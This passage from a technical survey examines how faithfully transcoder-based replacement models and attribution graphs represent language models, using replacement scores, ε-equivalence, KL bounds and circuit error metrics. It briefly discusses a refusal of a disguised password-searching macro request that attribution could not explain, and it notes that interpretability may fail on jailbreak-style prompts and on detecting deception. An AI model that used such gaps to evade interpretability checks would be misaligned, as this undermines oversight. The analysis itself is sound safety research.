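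$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}.$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$ adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes.

Every path traced back from the output logit $t$ ends at a token embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the part that ends at the embeddings $E$:

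$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{u \in E} B_{t,u}.$$

A path counts towards this score only if it runs from the prompt to the logit without starting at an error node. The completeness score is more forgiving. For each node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its direct input that comes from features and embeddings. Completeness is a weighted average of these shares. The logit's own share $f_t$ has a weight of 1, and each feature in the set $F$ of active features has a weight equal to its influence on the logit:

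$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{f_t + \sum_{i \in F} B_{t,i}\, f_i}{1 + \sum_{i \in F} B_{t,i}}.$$

Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. The completeness score is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75)/1.8$, or about 0.78. Each extra step can add more input from error nodes, which lowers the replacement score but not necessarily the completeness score.

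For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with their 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. These figures appear beside example graphs for a single prompt about patent examiners, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the general result.

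The CLT scores much higher than per-layer transcoders on replacement but only slightly higher on completeness. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because its paths are shorter, averaging 2.3 steps compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If every node on a path of $n$ steps gets a share $f$ of its input from non-error nodes, the replacement score should be about $f^n$. This gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the per-layer transcoders, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths appear beside graphs for a different prompt, so the close fit may be partly luck.

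If this is right, the CLT explains each step only slightly better and gains mostly by having fewer steps. Having fewer steps doesn't always make it more faithful to the original network. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT shortened the explanation by leaving out steps that the original may take.

### Why the scores are not error bounds

Replacement scores are shares of influence on particular prompts, measured with the error nodes in place. A score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the replacement model is 61% right, or that its outputs are within 39% of the original's.

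The $|x|$ example shows that such a share reveals little about the size of the error. For a positive input, everything reaches the output through the ReLU feature, so the replacement score is 1. For a negative input, the feature is off and the error node supplies the whole output, so the score is 0. With inputs spread evenly over $[-2, 2]$, the average score is 0.5 and the largest error is 2. Widening the range to $[-200, 200]$ leaves the average score at 0.5 but raises the largest error to 200.

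Dropping the signs can also hide an important error. Suppose a node receives +10 from one feature, −10 from another and +1 from an error node. The error node's share of the total absolute input is 1/21, or about 5%, but the two features cancel, so the error supplies the entire net input.

Thresholds cause a related problem. If a feature has a threshold of 2 and receives an input of 2.1, of which 0.2 comes from an error node, the error node supplies less than 10% of the input. Without it, the input falls to 1.9 and JumpReLU turns the feature off completely. The scores don't reflect this because they are computed on the graph with every error node present. They also exclude any effect the errors would have had on attention patterns, which are frozen.

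This is why a CLT can have a replacement score of 0.61 and still give the wrong top token half the time when it runs without error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call the top-token test a "hard" evaluation, because one mistake anywhere can spoil the output, and they call the graph scores "softer" evaluations.

Later measurements confirm that the scores and the reconstruction error can change independently. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The CLTs choose active features by thresholds, a fixed number in each layer, or a budget shared across layers. The researchers averaged the scores over 100 prompts on which the original model predicts the next token correctly.

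| CLT | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU version has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. The researchers attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths to follow. The best version's replacement score of 0.617 is almost the same as the 0.61 for the 18-layer model, where the CLT's reconstruction error was only about 11.5%. This comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but it is some evidence against treating the score as a measure of error.

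*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that in the extreme case where researchers use all of the original network's neurons as features, the replacement score is 1.0 because nothing is missing. The resulting graph is complete but about as hard to read as the original network, so a high score is useful only if the features are few and readable.

Scores can also depend on text length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calculated both scores for 300 conversations and found that they rose as the conversations went from two turns to six. The researchers suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that token embeddings may have a smaller share of the influence, but they haven't tested either explanation.

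The graphs that people read also leave out more than these figures imply. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it and count the removed nodes as errors. On one acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while their default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

### A refusal with no visible cause

Error nodes sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request to write an Office macro that searches for passwords. The request uses scrambled spelling and random capitals to disguise its purpose. The graph shows features related to refusal where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its cause in the request.

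The local replacement model still has exactly the same internal activations and logits as the original on this prompt, so its logits favour a refusal just as strongly. A researcher who checked only for this match could not tell that the explanation had failed.

Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised by this, because the prompt looks so unlike the CLT's training data. But people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts. If error nodes tend to be largest on such prompts, attribution graphs will be least informative in some of the cases where people most want an explanation.

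### What the errors contain

Research suggests that reconstruction errors have a good deal of structure, so ignoring them is harder to justify than it would be if they were random noise. Most of this research concerns SAEs, whose errors may differ from those of transcoders.

Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could predict an SAE's error from the activation being reconstructed. They used SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the formulas on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The formulas explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared size of the error, and between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector itself, averaged over its coordinates. Shi and colleagues caution that this average isn't the same as a share of the total error, because some coordinates vary much more than others.

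If an error is predictable, part of it can be corrected, as in the $|x|$ example. For inputs spread evenly over $[-2, 2]$, the best linear prediction of the error is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{x}{2}$, which explains 80% of its variance. Adding this to the stand-in gives $\frac{|x|}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$. The remaining error lies between $-\frac{1}{2}$ and $\frac{1}{2}$, a range half as wide as before, but the corrected stand-in is wrong on most positive inputs, where the original was exact. A similar correction might shrink the errors of a real transcoder. But Engels and colleagues measured average predictability on samples, which doesn't bound the error for any particular input.

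Larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues also found that the part of the error that no linear formula predicts stayed roughly constant as SAEs in the middle layers grew, if the number of active features stayed the same. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote their fitted formula for the unexplained share of the variance, where $d$ is the number of features:

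$$0.186 + 2.708\, d^{-0.317}.$$

By this formula, about 31% is unexplained with 16,000 features and 22% with a million, and no number of features brings it below 18.6%. This limit is an extrapolation for one kind of SAE, and a different method might do better. Still, the limit suggests that researchers shouldn't count on more features alone to eliminate error nodes.

Some of the remaining error may come from the SAE, and some from network activity that doesn't break down into a few features. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error separately. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and learned less interpretable features, which suggests that this part contains fewer undiscovered features. But both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

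It is less clear how harmful the errors are for their size. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Gurnee that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction damages predictions more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. The effect disappeared in follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, which instead moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Networks are probably fairly insensitive to random directions, and SAE errors probably point in directions that matter about as much as ordinary differences between activations.

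An error node's size is a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance at one place in a network had no effect on the network's behaviour after the first token. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations used 593 features for that direction, while one trained on the network's output used two. Minimizing squared error favours reproducing whatever is large, so an error node could be small and still contain something the network's behaviour depends on.

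In work by Marks and colleagues, circuits of about 100 nodes explained most of a 70-million-parameter model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. However, according to Shi and colleagues, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of the circuit relied on a part that nobody had interpreted.

*Cross-Layer TopK* reports that CLT errors were largest in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Features in the middle of a network tend to be more abstract, so the explanation may be weakest for the steps between recognising the prompt's words and choosing the answer's.

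### The defence: graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues use an attribution graph to generate hypotheses about how the original network works, not to prove them. One hypothesis might be that one feature activates another, which then makes a certain word more likely. They test these hypotheses by changing features inside the original network and observing the effects. On this view, the evidence comes from these tests, so the exact match doesn't need to provide it.

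Error nodes are also a sensible choice for this purpose. Without them, the researchers would be tracing features in a model that often gives a different answer from the original, and many of their hypotheses would be about the CLT's mistakes. Error nodes give every feature the value that the CLT would compute from the original model's activations. They also show how much is missing and where. In the malware example, it was clear from the graph that the refusal was unexplained.

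The defence works well for positive claims. Suppose a graph suggests that basketball features raise the logit for "basketball". If suppressing those features in the original model lowers that logit, the claim has support however many error nodes the graph contains.

It works much less well for claims that something is absent. A graph can only suggest hypotheses about the features in it, so if the real cause of an answer is inside an error node, researchers using the graph won't know to test for it. This is a second reason, besides the proxy fidelity problem, why failing to find deception features is only weak evidence that deception is absent.

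The successes are also selective. Shi and colleagues report that, in the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged their explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That rate is useful for finding mechanisms to study. But to support a claim about how the model behaves on prompts nobody has examined, researchers would need to replace the recorded constants with a limit on the error that holds for all those prompts.

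## Which relation should hold, and how much difference it can allow

A limit on the error could apply to the logits, to the probabilities or only to the choice of top token. Two models can satisfy one of these limits and fail another. Below, $f(x)$ is the original network's list of logits on a prompt $x$, $g(x)$ is the replacement model's list, and $D$ is the input domain.

### The relations

Exact equality means that $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$. This is what a chip designer's miter tests. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, use two looser relations to compare a network with a compressed copy. Under the first, ε-equivalence,

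$$\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the length of a vector, and different norms can give very different values for the same error. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and every logit is off by 0.01. The maximum norm, which is the largest single difference, is 0.01, while the Euclidean norm, which is ordinary distance, is about 2.2. Below, ε bounds the maximum norm, so ε-equivalence means that no logit differs by more than ε.

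The second relation, top-1 equivalence, requires both networks to rank the same output first on every input in $D$. Teuber and colleagues consider ε-equivalence suitable for networks that predict quantities and top-1 equivalence for networks that choose between categories.

A language model can be used in both ways. If the software always picks the most likely token, top-1 equivalence is enough to guarantee identical text. The two models choose the same first token, the software adds it to the same prompt, and so they choose the same second token. This requires $D$ to include each prompt with the generated text added to it. But chatbots often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and then the whole distribution matters.

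The usual measure of closeness for distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the softmax function produces from $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit. Its value depends on which model comes first. If the original gives two tokens 50% each and the replacement gives them 99% and 1%, the divergence is 1.61 with the original first and 0.64 with the replacement first. Putting the original first gives a large divergence when the replacement assigns a very low probability to a token that is likely under the original.

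### What a limit on the logits guarantees

ε-equivalence implies top-1 equivalence on every prompt where the original is decided enough. Suppose the original ranks token $i$ first, and its logit exceeds every other logit by more than $2\varepsilon$. The replacement can lower that logit by at most ε and raise any other logit $j$ by at most ε, so

$$g_i \ge f_i - \varepsilon > f_j + \varepsilon \ge g_j.$$

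Token $i$ therefore stays first. A margin of exactly $2\varepsilon$ isn't enough, because the two logits could then meet in a tie.

On the Michael Jordan prompt, the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. No other token can have more than 35%, so the logit for "basketball" is higher than any other by at least $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62. Any replacement that keeps every logit within 0.3 of the original model's will also rank "basketball" first.

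A limit on the logits also limits the KL divergence. Since $p_i = e^{f_i}/Z_f$, where $Z_f$ is the sum of $e^{f_j}$ over all tokens,

$$\ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} = (f_i - g_i) + (\ln Z_g - \ln Z_f).$$

The first bracket is at most ε. Every term in $Z_g$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the matching term in $Z_f$, so the second bracket is at most ε too. The log ratio is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ for every token, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

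This bound is very loose for small ε. By Taylor's theorem, the KL divergence equals half the variance of the differences $g_i - f_i$, weighted by the softmax probabilities at some point on the straight line between the two sets of logits. Numbers between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ have a variance of at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, which is tighter than the earlier bound whenever ε is below 4.

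| ε | KL at most ($2\varepsilon$) | KL at most ($\varepsilon^2/2$) | A token the original gives 65% | Original's confidence that guarantees the same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 64.5% to 65.5% | above 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 60% to 69% | above 55% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% to 93% | above 88% |

The last column assumes the worst case, where one other token has all the remaining probability. If many tokens share it, a lower confidence is enough.

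The converse of each of these implications is false. With two tokens, the logits $(10, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0)$ have the same top token, but its probability is over 99.9% in one model and only 52% in the other. The logits $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$ have different top tokens, but a KL divergence of only 0.00005. A small KL divergence also allows very large logit differences on tokens that are very unlikely under both models. This matters if the researcher is studying a rare output, such as a dangerous instruction that the original almost never gives.

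ε-equivalence is too strict in one respect. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a replacement whose logits are all 5 too high makes the same predictions as the original but still fails the check. A checker can avoid this by first subtracting from the replacement's logits the constant that makes the largest remaining difference as small as possible. The new ε is half the gap between the largest and smallest of the differences $g_i - f_i$, and the guarantees above hold with this smaller value.

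### Why ε-equivalence is not strictly an equivalence

ε-equivalence is not an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense, because it isn't transitive: A can be ε-equivalent to B, and B to C, without A being ε-equivalent to C. Suppose three models agree on everything except one logit, which is 0 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. With ε = 0.1, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third don't match because they are 0.2 apart.

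Chip designers rely on transitivity when they connect two very different circuits through a chain of intermediate designs. With neural networks, the tolerances add up, so a chain of 20 steps that each allow a difference of 0.1 guarantees only that the two ends are within 2 of each other. KL divergence can grow even faster because, for small differences, it rises with the square of the distance. Twenty equal steps in the same direction therefore give about 400 times the divergence of one step. Top-1 equivalence is transitive if every model breaks ties by the same rule.

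Two replacement models for the same network can also differ from each other by up to $2\varepsilon$ when each is within ε of the original. Two transcoders that disagree may therefore both have passed the test.

### Refinement

The relations so far compare two outputs. Refinement compares an output with a set of permitted outputs. Let $E$ be a set of possible errors, and let $g(x) + E$ be everything one can get by adding an error from $E$ to the replacement's output. The original refines this description if

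$$f(x) \in g(x) + E \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

As with the bounded set in the $|x|$ example, any property that holds for every output in $g(x) + E$ also holds for the original. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model always ranks "no" above "yes" on a set of prompts. The replacement's logit for "no" exceeds its logit for "yes" by at least 1 on every prompt, and $E$ allows each logit to be off by at most 0.3. The gap in the original is then at least $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so the original also ranks "no" above "yes" on every prompt.

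Suppose the gap in the replacement is sometimes only 0.5. The replacement still ranks "no" first on every prompt, but the original's gap could be as low as −0.1, so the researcher can no longer conclude that the original does too. Nor can the researcher conclude that the original ever prefers "yes", because, as with a false mismatch at a cut point, the difference that would reverse the ranking may never occur.

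Refinement also gives weak support for claims that compare two prompts. Suppose a replacement gives identical logits for two prompts that differ only in a person's name. If its error on every logit is +0.3 for one prompt and −0.3 for the other, each of the original's logits differs by 0.6 between the prompts. A researcher who wants to show that the original ignores the name needs to bound both the size of the error and how much it changes between such prompts.

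In chip design, the revised design usually has to stay within what the reference allows. Here the roles are reversed, and the original network has to stay within the loose description given by the replacement and its error set, because the researcher wants to learn about the original. Containment in the other direction would let the researcher infer properties of the replacement from those of the original, which is of little use.

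If $E$ is the set of all vectors whose entries are between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, refinement is the same as ε-equivalence. Other choices of $E$ can support more claims. For example, if the only errors $E$ allows raise or lower all the logits by the same amount, both models always have the same top token, however large the errors are. A larger $E$ makes refinement easier to prove, but fewer properties hold across the whole set. If $E$ contains every vector, refinement always holds and is uninformative.

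### How approximate circuit designers measure error

Designers of approximate circuits have worked for years on how to measure deliberate errors. *Designing Approximate Arithmetic Circuits with Combined Error Constraints* (Češka, Matyáš and colleagues, 2022) compares several measures. The worst-case error is the largest difference between the approximate and correct results over all inputs. The mean absolute error is the average size of that difference. The error rate is the share of inputs for which the result is wrong by any amount.

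These measures can rank two circuits in opposite orders. An 8-bit multiplier has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. Suppose circuit A's output is always 1 too high, while circuit B is correct for every pair except one, where its highest output bit is wrong.

| | Worst-case error | Mean absolute error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Circuit B | 32,768 | 0.5 | 0.0015% |

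B is better on two of the three measures but occasionally makes disastrous errors. Meng, Qian and De Micheli (2025) point out in *Simulation-Guided Approximate Logic Synthesis Under the Maximum Error Constraint* that occasional large errors can leave visible marks in an image even when the average error is low.

Češka and colleagues tested how well limiting one measure of a circuit's error controls the others. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design 8-bit multipliers that save power while keeping a chosen measure below a limit. They ran it more than 27,000 times and checked circuits on all 65,536 input pairs. Limiting a single measure never gave good results on all the others. Mean and worst-case error were fairly closely related, and when the researchers limited the mean error, the worst-case error never exceeded 3.2 times that limit. Error rate conflicted with the other measures,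 so circuits designed for a low error rate did badly on them and vice versa. Limiting the error rate together with either the worst-case or the mean error gave good results on nearly all measures.

Two of their constraints failed badly when used alone. One limited the average *signed* error, in which results that are too high cancel results that are too low, and the algorithm removed much of the circuit. The other required only that multiplying by 0 give exactly 0, and it produced circuits that always return 0.

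The same measures have rough counterparts for replacement models, although the circuit papers don't make this comparison. Worst-case error corresponds to ε-equivalence. Error rate corresponds to the share of prompts on which the top tokens differ, which was 50% in the test by Ameisen and colleagues. Mean absolute error roughly corresponds to mean KL divergence. If these measures conflict for networks as they do for multipliers, researchers should report at least two of them, such as a limit on the difference in logits and a rate of top-token disagreement. The factor of 3.2 probably won't transfer, since a network has far more possible inputs than a multiplier and its errors may occur mostly on a few strange ones.

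Meng and colleagues enforce a worst-case limit with an error miter, which outputs 1 when the deviation between the two circuits exceeds a bound $B$. If a SAT solver proves that the miter never outputs 1, the worst-case error is at most $B$. The designer first has to choose the function that measures deviation. The binary outputs 0111 and 1000 stand for 7 and 8, so they differ by only 1 as numbers but in all four bits. The outputs 0000 and 1000 differ by 8 as numbers but in only one bit. Numerical distance suits adders and multipliers, while counting differing bits suits error-correcting circuits.

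Meng and colleagues also run circuits on sample inputs, up to 8,192 at a time, but only to reject candidates. The largest error on a sample can't exceed the true maximum, so sampling can prove that a circuit exceeds the error limit but not that it stays within it. The same is true of the largest logit difference a researcher finds on a set of prompts.

*Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* (2020) explains that a SAT solver suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether the error ever exceeds a bound, but mean errors and error rates require counting the inputs that produce each error. Designers do this counting with binary decision diagrams, which store a logical function compactly. *Optimization of BDD-based Approximation Error Metrics Calculations* (2022) reports that these diagrams work only for less complex circuits such as adders, whereas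 SAT solvers can handle the worst-case error of multipliers up to 32 bits.

Interpretability researchers usually have the opposite problem. They can estimate an average reasonably precisely by running both models on a few thousand prompts, but it is very hard to prove anything about the worst case.

### Choosing the tolerance

It is best to start with the claim that the replacement has to support. If the claim is about which token comes first, ε has to be less than half the original's smallest margin on the domain. If the claim is that the original gives a certain answer a probability of at least 60%, and the replacement gives it at least 65%, an ε of 0.1 is just small enough. A claim that a harmful answer has less than one chance in a million needs a different kind of limit, because an ε of 1 could allow a sevenfold change in a probability that small.

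For some claims, ε can vary between prompts. A researcher could require a tight match where the original model's margin is small and allow a larger difference elsewhere. Ordinary text will almost certainly contain some near ties, where no useful ε guarantees the same top token. It may then make more sense to require the same top token only where the original's margin exceeds a stated amount, and to report how many prompts this excludes.

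Computer arithmetic sets a lower limit on the tolerance. The order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them, and that order can change with the hardware or with how many prompts it processes together. The same network can therefore give slightly different logits for the same prompt. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a model stores its logits in this format, a single rounding can change a logit near 20 by 0.125. With a tolerance of 0.01, that change would make the original fail a comparison with itself. If its top two logits were nearly tied, it could also fail top-1 equivalence.

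A researcher can measure this variation by running the original under several settings and recording the largest difference in any logit. A tolerance smaller than that difference is too small to be meaningful, but a larger one is not necessarily acceptable. A replacement that stayed within the variation would match the original far more closely than any transcoder-based model reported so far.

Researchers also judge replacements by how much they raise the prediction loss, which for a single token is $-\ln$ of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. ε-equivalence limits this increase, because no log probability can change by more than $2\varepsilon$. But a small average increase in loss does not imply a small ε. An average increase of 0.02 over 1,000 tokens could come from a small change on every token, or from no change on 999 tokens and an increase of 20 on the other, which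 makes that token about 500 million times less likely.

Loss also has the weakness that Češka and colleagues found in signed error. A replacement can do better than the original on some tokens and worse on others, and these differences cancel, so a model with the same loss as the original may still disagree with it often. For these reasons, loss is useful for spotting a bad replacement but is a poor basis for ε.

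Another approach is to fix the relation and keep changing the replacement until it passes. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) does this for quantization, which saves memory by storing a network's weights with fewer bits. A search algorithm proposes a number of bits for each layer, and a verifier checks whether the result is top-1 equivalent to the original on a region of inputs. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the next proposal must also agree with the original on that input. Matos and colleagues chose this test because average accuracy can hide specific inputs on which a quantized network does much worse. Their networks were tiny, with at most 300 ReLU units, though their description leaves unclear whether that limit is per network or per layer. They could also always add bits to bring a quantized network as close to the original as they liked, whereas transcoders have no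 equally reliable way to get closer.

### A floor set by JumpReLU

JumpReLU transcoders can't get arbitrarily close to an MLP on a continuous range of inputs. This limit doesn't appear in the transcoder papers discussed above, but it follows from a short argument.

Take two inputs to an MLP, $x$ and $x'$. Let $J$ be the distance between the transcoder's outputs on them, and let $\delta$ be the distance between the MLP's outputs. One way to get from the transcoder's first output to its second is to go to the MLP's first output, then to the MLP's second output, and then to the transcoder's second. This route can't be shorter than the direct one, so

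$$J \le \|\hat{y}(x) - y(x)\| + \delta + \|y(x') - \hat{y}(x')\|.$$

The two errors therefore add up to at least $J - \delta$, and the larger of them is at least $(J - \delta)/2$.

Now put $x$ and $x'$ on opposite sides of one feature's threshold and move them together. An ordinary MLP is continuous, so $\delta$ shrinks to zero. The feature, however, still switches from 0 on one side to its threshold value $\tau$ on the other. If $w$ is the feature's output vector, $J$ approaches $\tau\|w\|$, and so

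$$\text{worst-case error} \ge \frac{\tau\|w\|}{2}.$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and an output vector of length 2, the jump is 1 and the worst-case error is at least 0.5. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer that the feature writes to has its own lower bound on the worst-case error.

The argument assumes that no other feature crosses its threshold at the same place and cancels the jump. It also assumes that the domain includes activations just below and just above the threshold. A solver that checks a continuous region will usually include them. Real prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they produce separate activations, which may not be that close together. The version with $J$ and $\delta$ still applies to any pair of real prompts, and a researcher can measure both numbers. It also applies to logits. If the replacement's logits change by $J$ between two prompts and the original's change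 by only $\delta$, then ε is at least $(J-\delta)/2$.

More training data won't remove the floor unless training also changes the thresholds or the output vectors. Lowering a threshold reduces the jump but lets more weak activations through, which makes the explanation harder to read. A transcoder with plain ReLU features has no jumps and so avoids this floor, but it may have larger errors elsewhere. In a TopK transcoder, if two features with output vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ tie for the last place at an activation of $a$, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other and make the output jump by $a\|w_1 - w_2\|$.

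A few original networks jump too. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their many MLPs, and their output can change suddenly when the choice of MLPs changes. The floor doesn't apply at those points.

### Whether the internal steps have to match

These relations compare only outputs, so none of them solves the proxy fidelity problem. Some researchers have proposed relations that cover the internal steps too.

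*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from abstract interpretation, a method for analyzing programs with simplified values in place of the real ones. It treats an explanation as a readable program with the same number of steps as the network. At each step, a function α translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. A valid explanation must satisfy each of four axioms on all but a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a given distribution.

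| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The symbols after the first $i$ steps of the network and of the program |
| Component equivalence | The symbols after step $i$, when the program starts that step from the network's own previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the program takes over its first $i$ steps |
| Component replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the program takes over step $i$ alone |

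If $t_{\le i}$ stands for the first $i$ steps of the network and $h_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ steps of the program, prefix equivalence is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Here, ε is an error rate, not a distance between logits. The axioms require outputs that either match or don't, so Palumbo and colleagues reduce the logits to the top token or the top few tokens. They estimate ε from a test set and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

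They tried this on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The formulas have ten clauses, each joining two variables or their negations with OR. In their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test different ways of assigning true and false to the variables, and the model answers yes if any of those neurons is active. They described these neurons both with small decision trees and with simpler lists of assignments joined by OR.

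The decision trees matched the neurons better, with an ε of 0.18 compared with 0.31 for the lists. But when the explanations replaced those steps in the network, the final answer changed slightly more often with the trees (ε of 0.013) than with the lists (0.003). A researcher who checked only outputs would have chosen the lists, even though they match the neurons less well.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as the same symbol. For the first layer, ε was 0.00004 if the order of the two parts of a clause didn't matter and 0.85 if it did. Ignoring the order is reasonable there, since "A or B" means the same as "B or A". The choice is harder to defend in a second network, trained on modular addition (adding numbers and taking the remainder). The explanation matched perfectly when Palumbo and colleagues treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps.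 When they rounded the values at one step to a single decimal place, ε was 1, so the explanation failed completely. They acknowledge that the first definition limits how well the axioms can check the network's internal behaviour.

The translation functions can also hide differences. Suppose a network stores $1/x$ at some step where the explanation stores $x$, and both reach the same answer. If α can be any function, it can turn $1/x$ into $x$, and the two match. If α has to be linear, it can't do this for more than a couple of values, and the axioms reveal the difference. How strict the axioms are therefore depends on how much computation the translations may do.

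The replaceability axioms have close counterparts in work on transcoders. Replacing a single MLP with its transcoder tests something like component replaceability, and replacing every MLP up to a given layer tests something like prefix replaceability. A replacement model that matches the original's top token half the time has an ε of about 0.5. The equivalence axioms are harder to apply because researchers would have to decide which numerical feature activations to count as equal.

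In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an interpretation when nobody has written that interpretation down. Many networks can implement the same algorithm, and one network can fit several algorithms at different levels of detail, so they compare the sets of networks that implement each interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For approximate matches, they measure how far a network in either set can be from the nearest network in the other.

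The strictness of equivalence also depends on the interpretation's level of detail. If the interpretation is just "gives the right answer", every network that gives the right answer implements it, so equivalence means very little. Equivalence becomes almost as strict as equality when the interpretation is the complete circuit, because only that circuit implements it.

Nobody can list all the networks in a family, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation called Congruity. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether a model's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer to the other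 model half the time.

They tested it on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers use six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding. They also compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier work that found different circuits in each family.

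Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that link similar activations to similar interpretations. The bounds assume that the two models' outputs on the task differ by less than some limit, so their relation needs something like ε-equivalence first. The bounds are more useful for ruling equivalence out than for establishing it. If the activations differ by much more than the outputs do, the interpretations can't be very close. But unless each interpretation is detailed enough to exclude most other networks, similar activations don't show that the interpretations are close.

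Palumbo and colleagues' method needs an explicit explanation to check, and a replacement model's features provide at least the raw material for one. Congruity needs no explanation, but Sun and Toneva did not test it on replacement models, where it would be hard to interpret. A high score could be misleading because transcoders imitate MLP outputs, so the two models' activations should be similar even if the transcoder computes them differently, as the CLT may have done on the Copenhagen prompt. A low score could also be misleading, since reconstruction errors alone might make the replacement differ more from the original than the original's own variants do.

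## The inputs on which the two models must agree

Each of these relations holds or fails on a particular input domain $D$, and a larger domain is never easier to satisfy. If every prompt in $D_1$ is also in $D_2$, then

$$\max_{x \in D_1} \|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \max_{x \in D_2} \|f(x) - g(x)\|.$$

The meaning of a passed check depends on which inputs it covered. A replacement model whose logits stay within 0.3 of the original's on a hundred prompts may be off by 5 on some prompt in a set of a thousand. Researchers can check a finite list of prompts, a continuous region around known inputs, a random sample from some distribution, or every input the network accepts.

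### Finite lists

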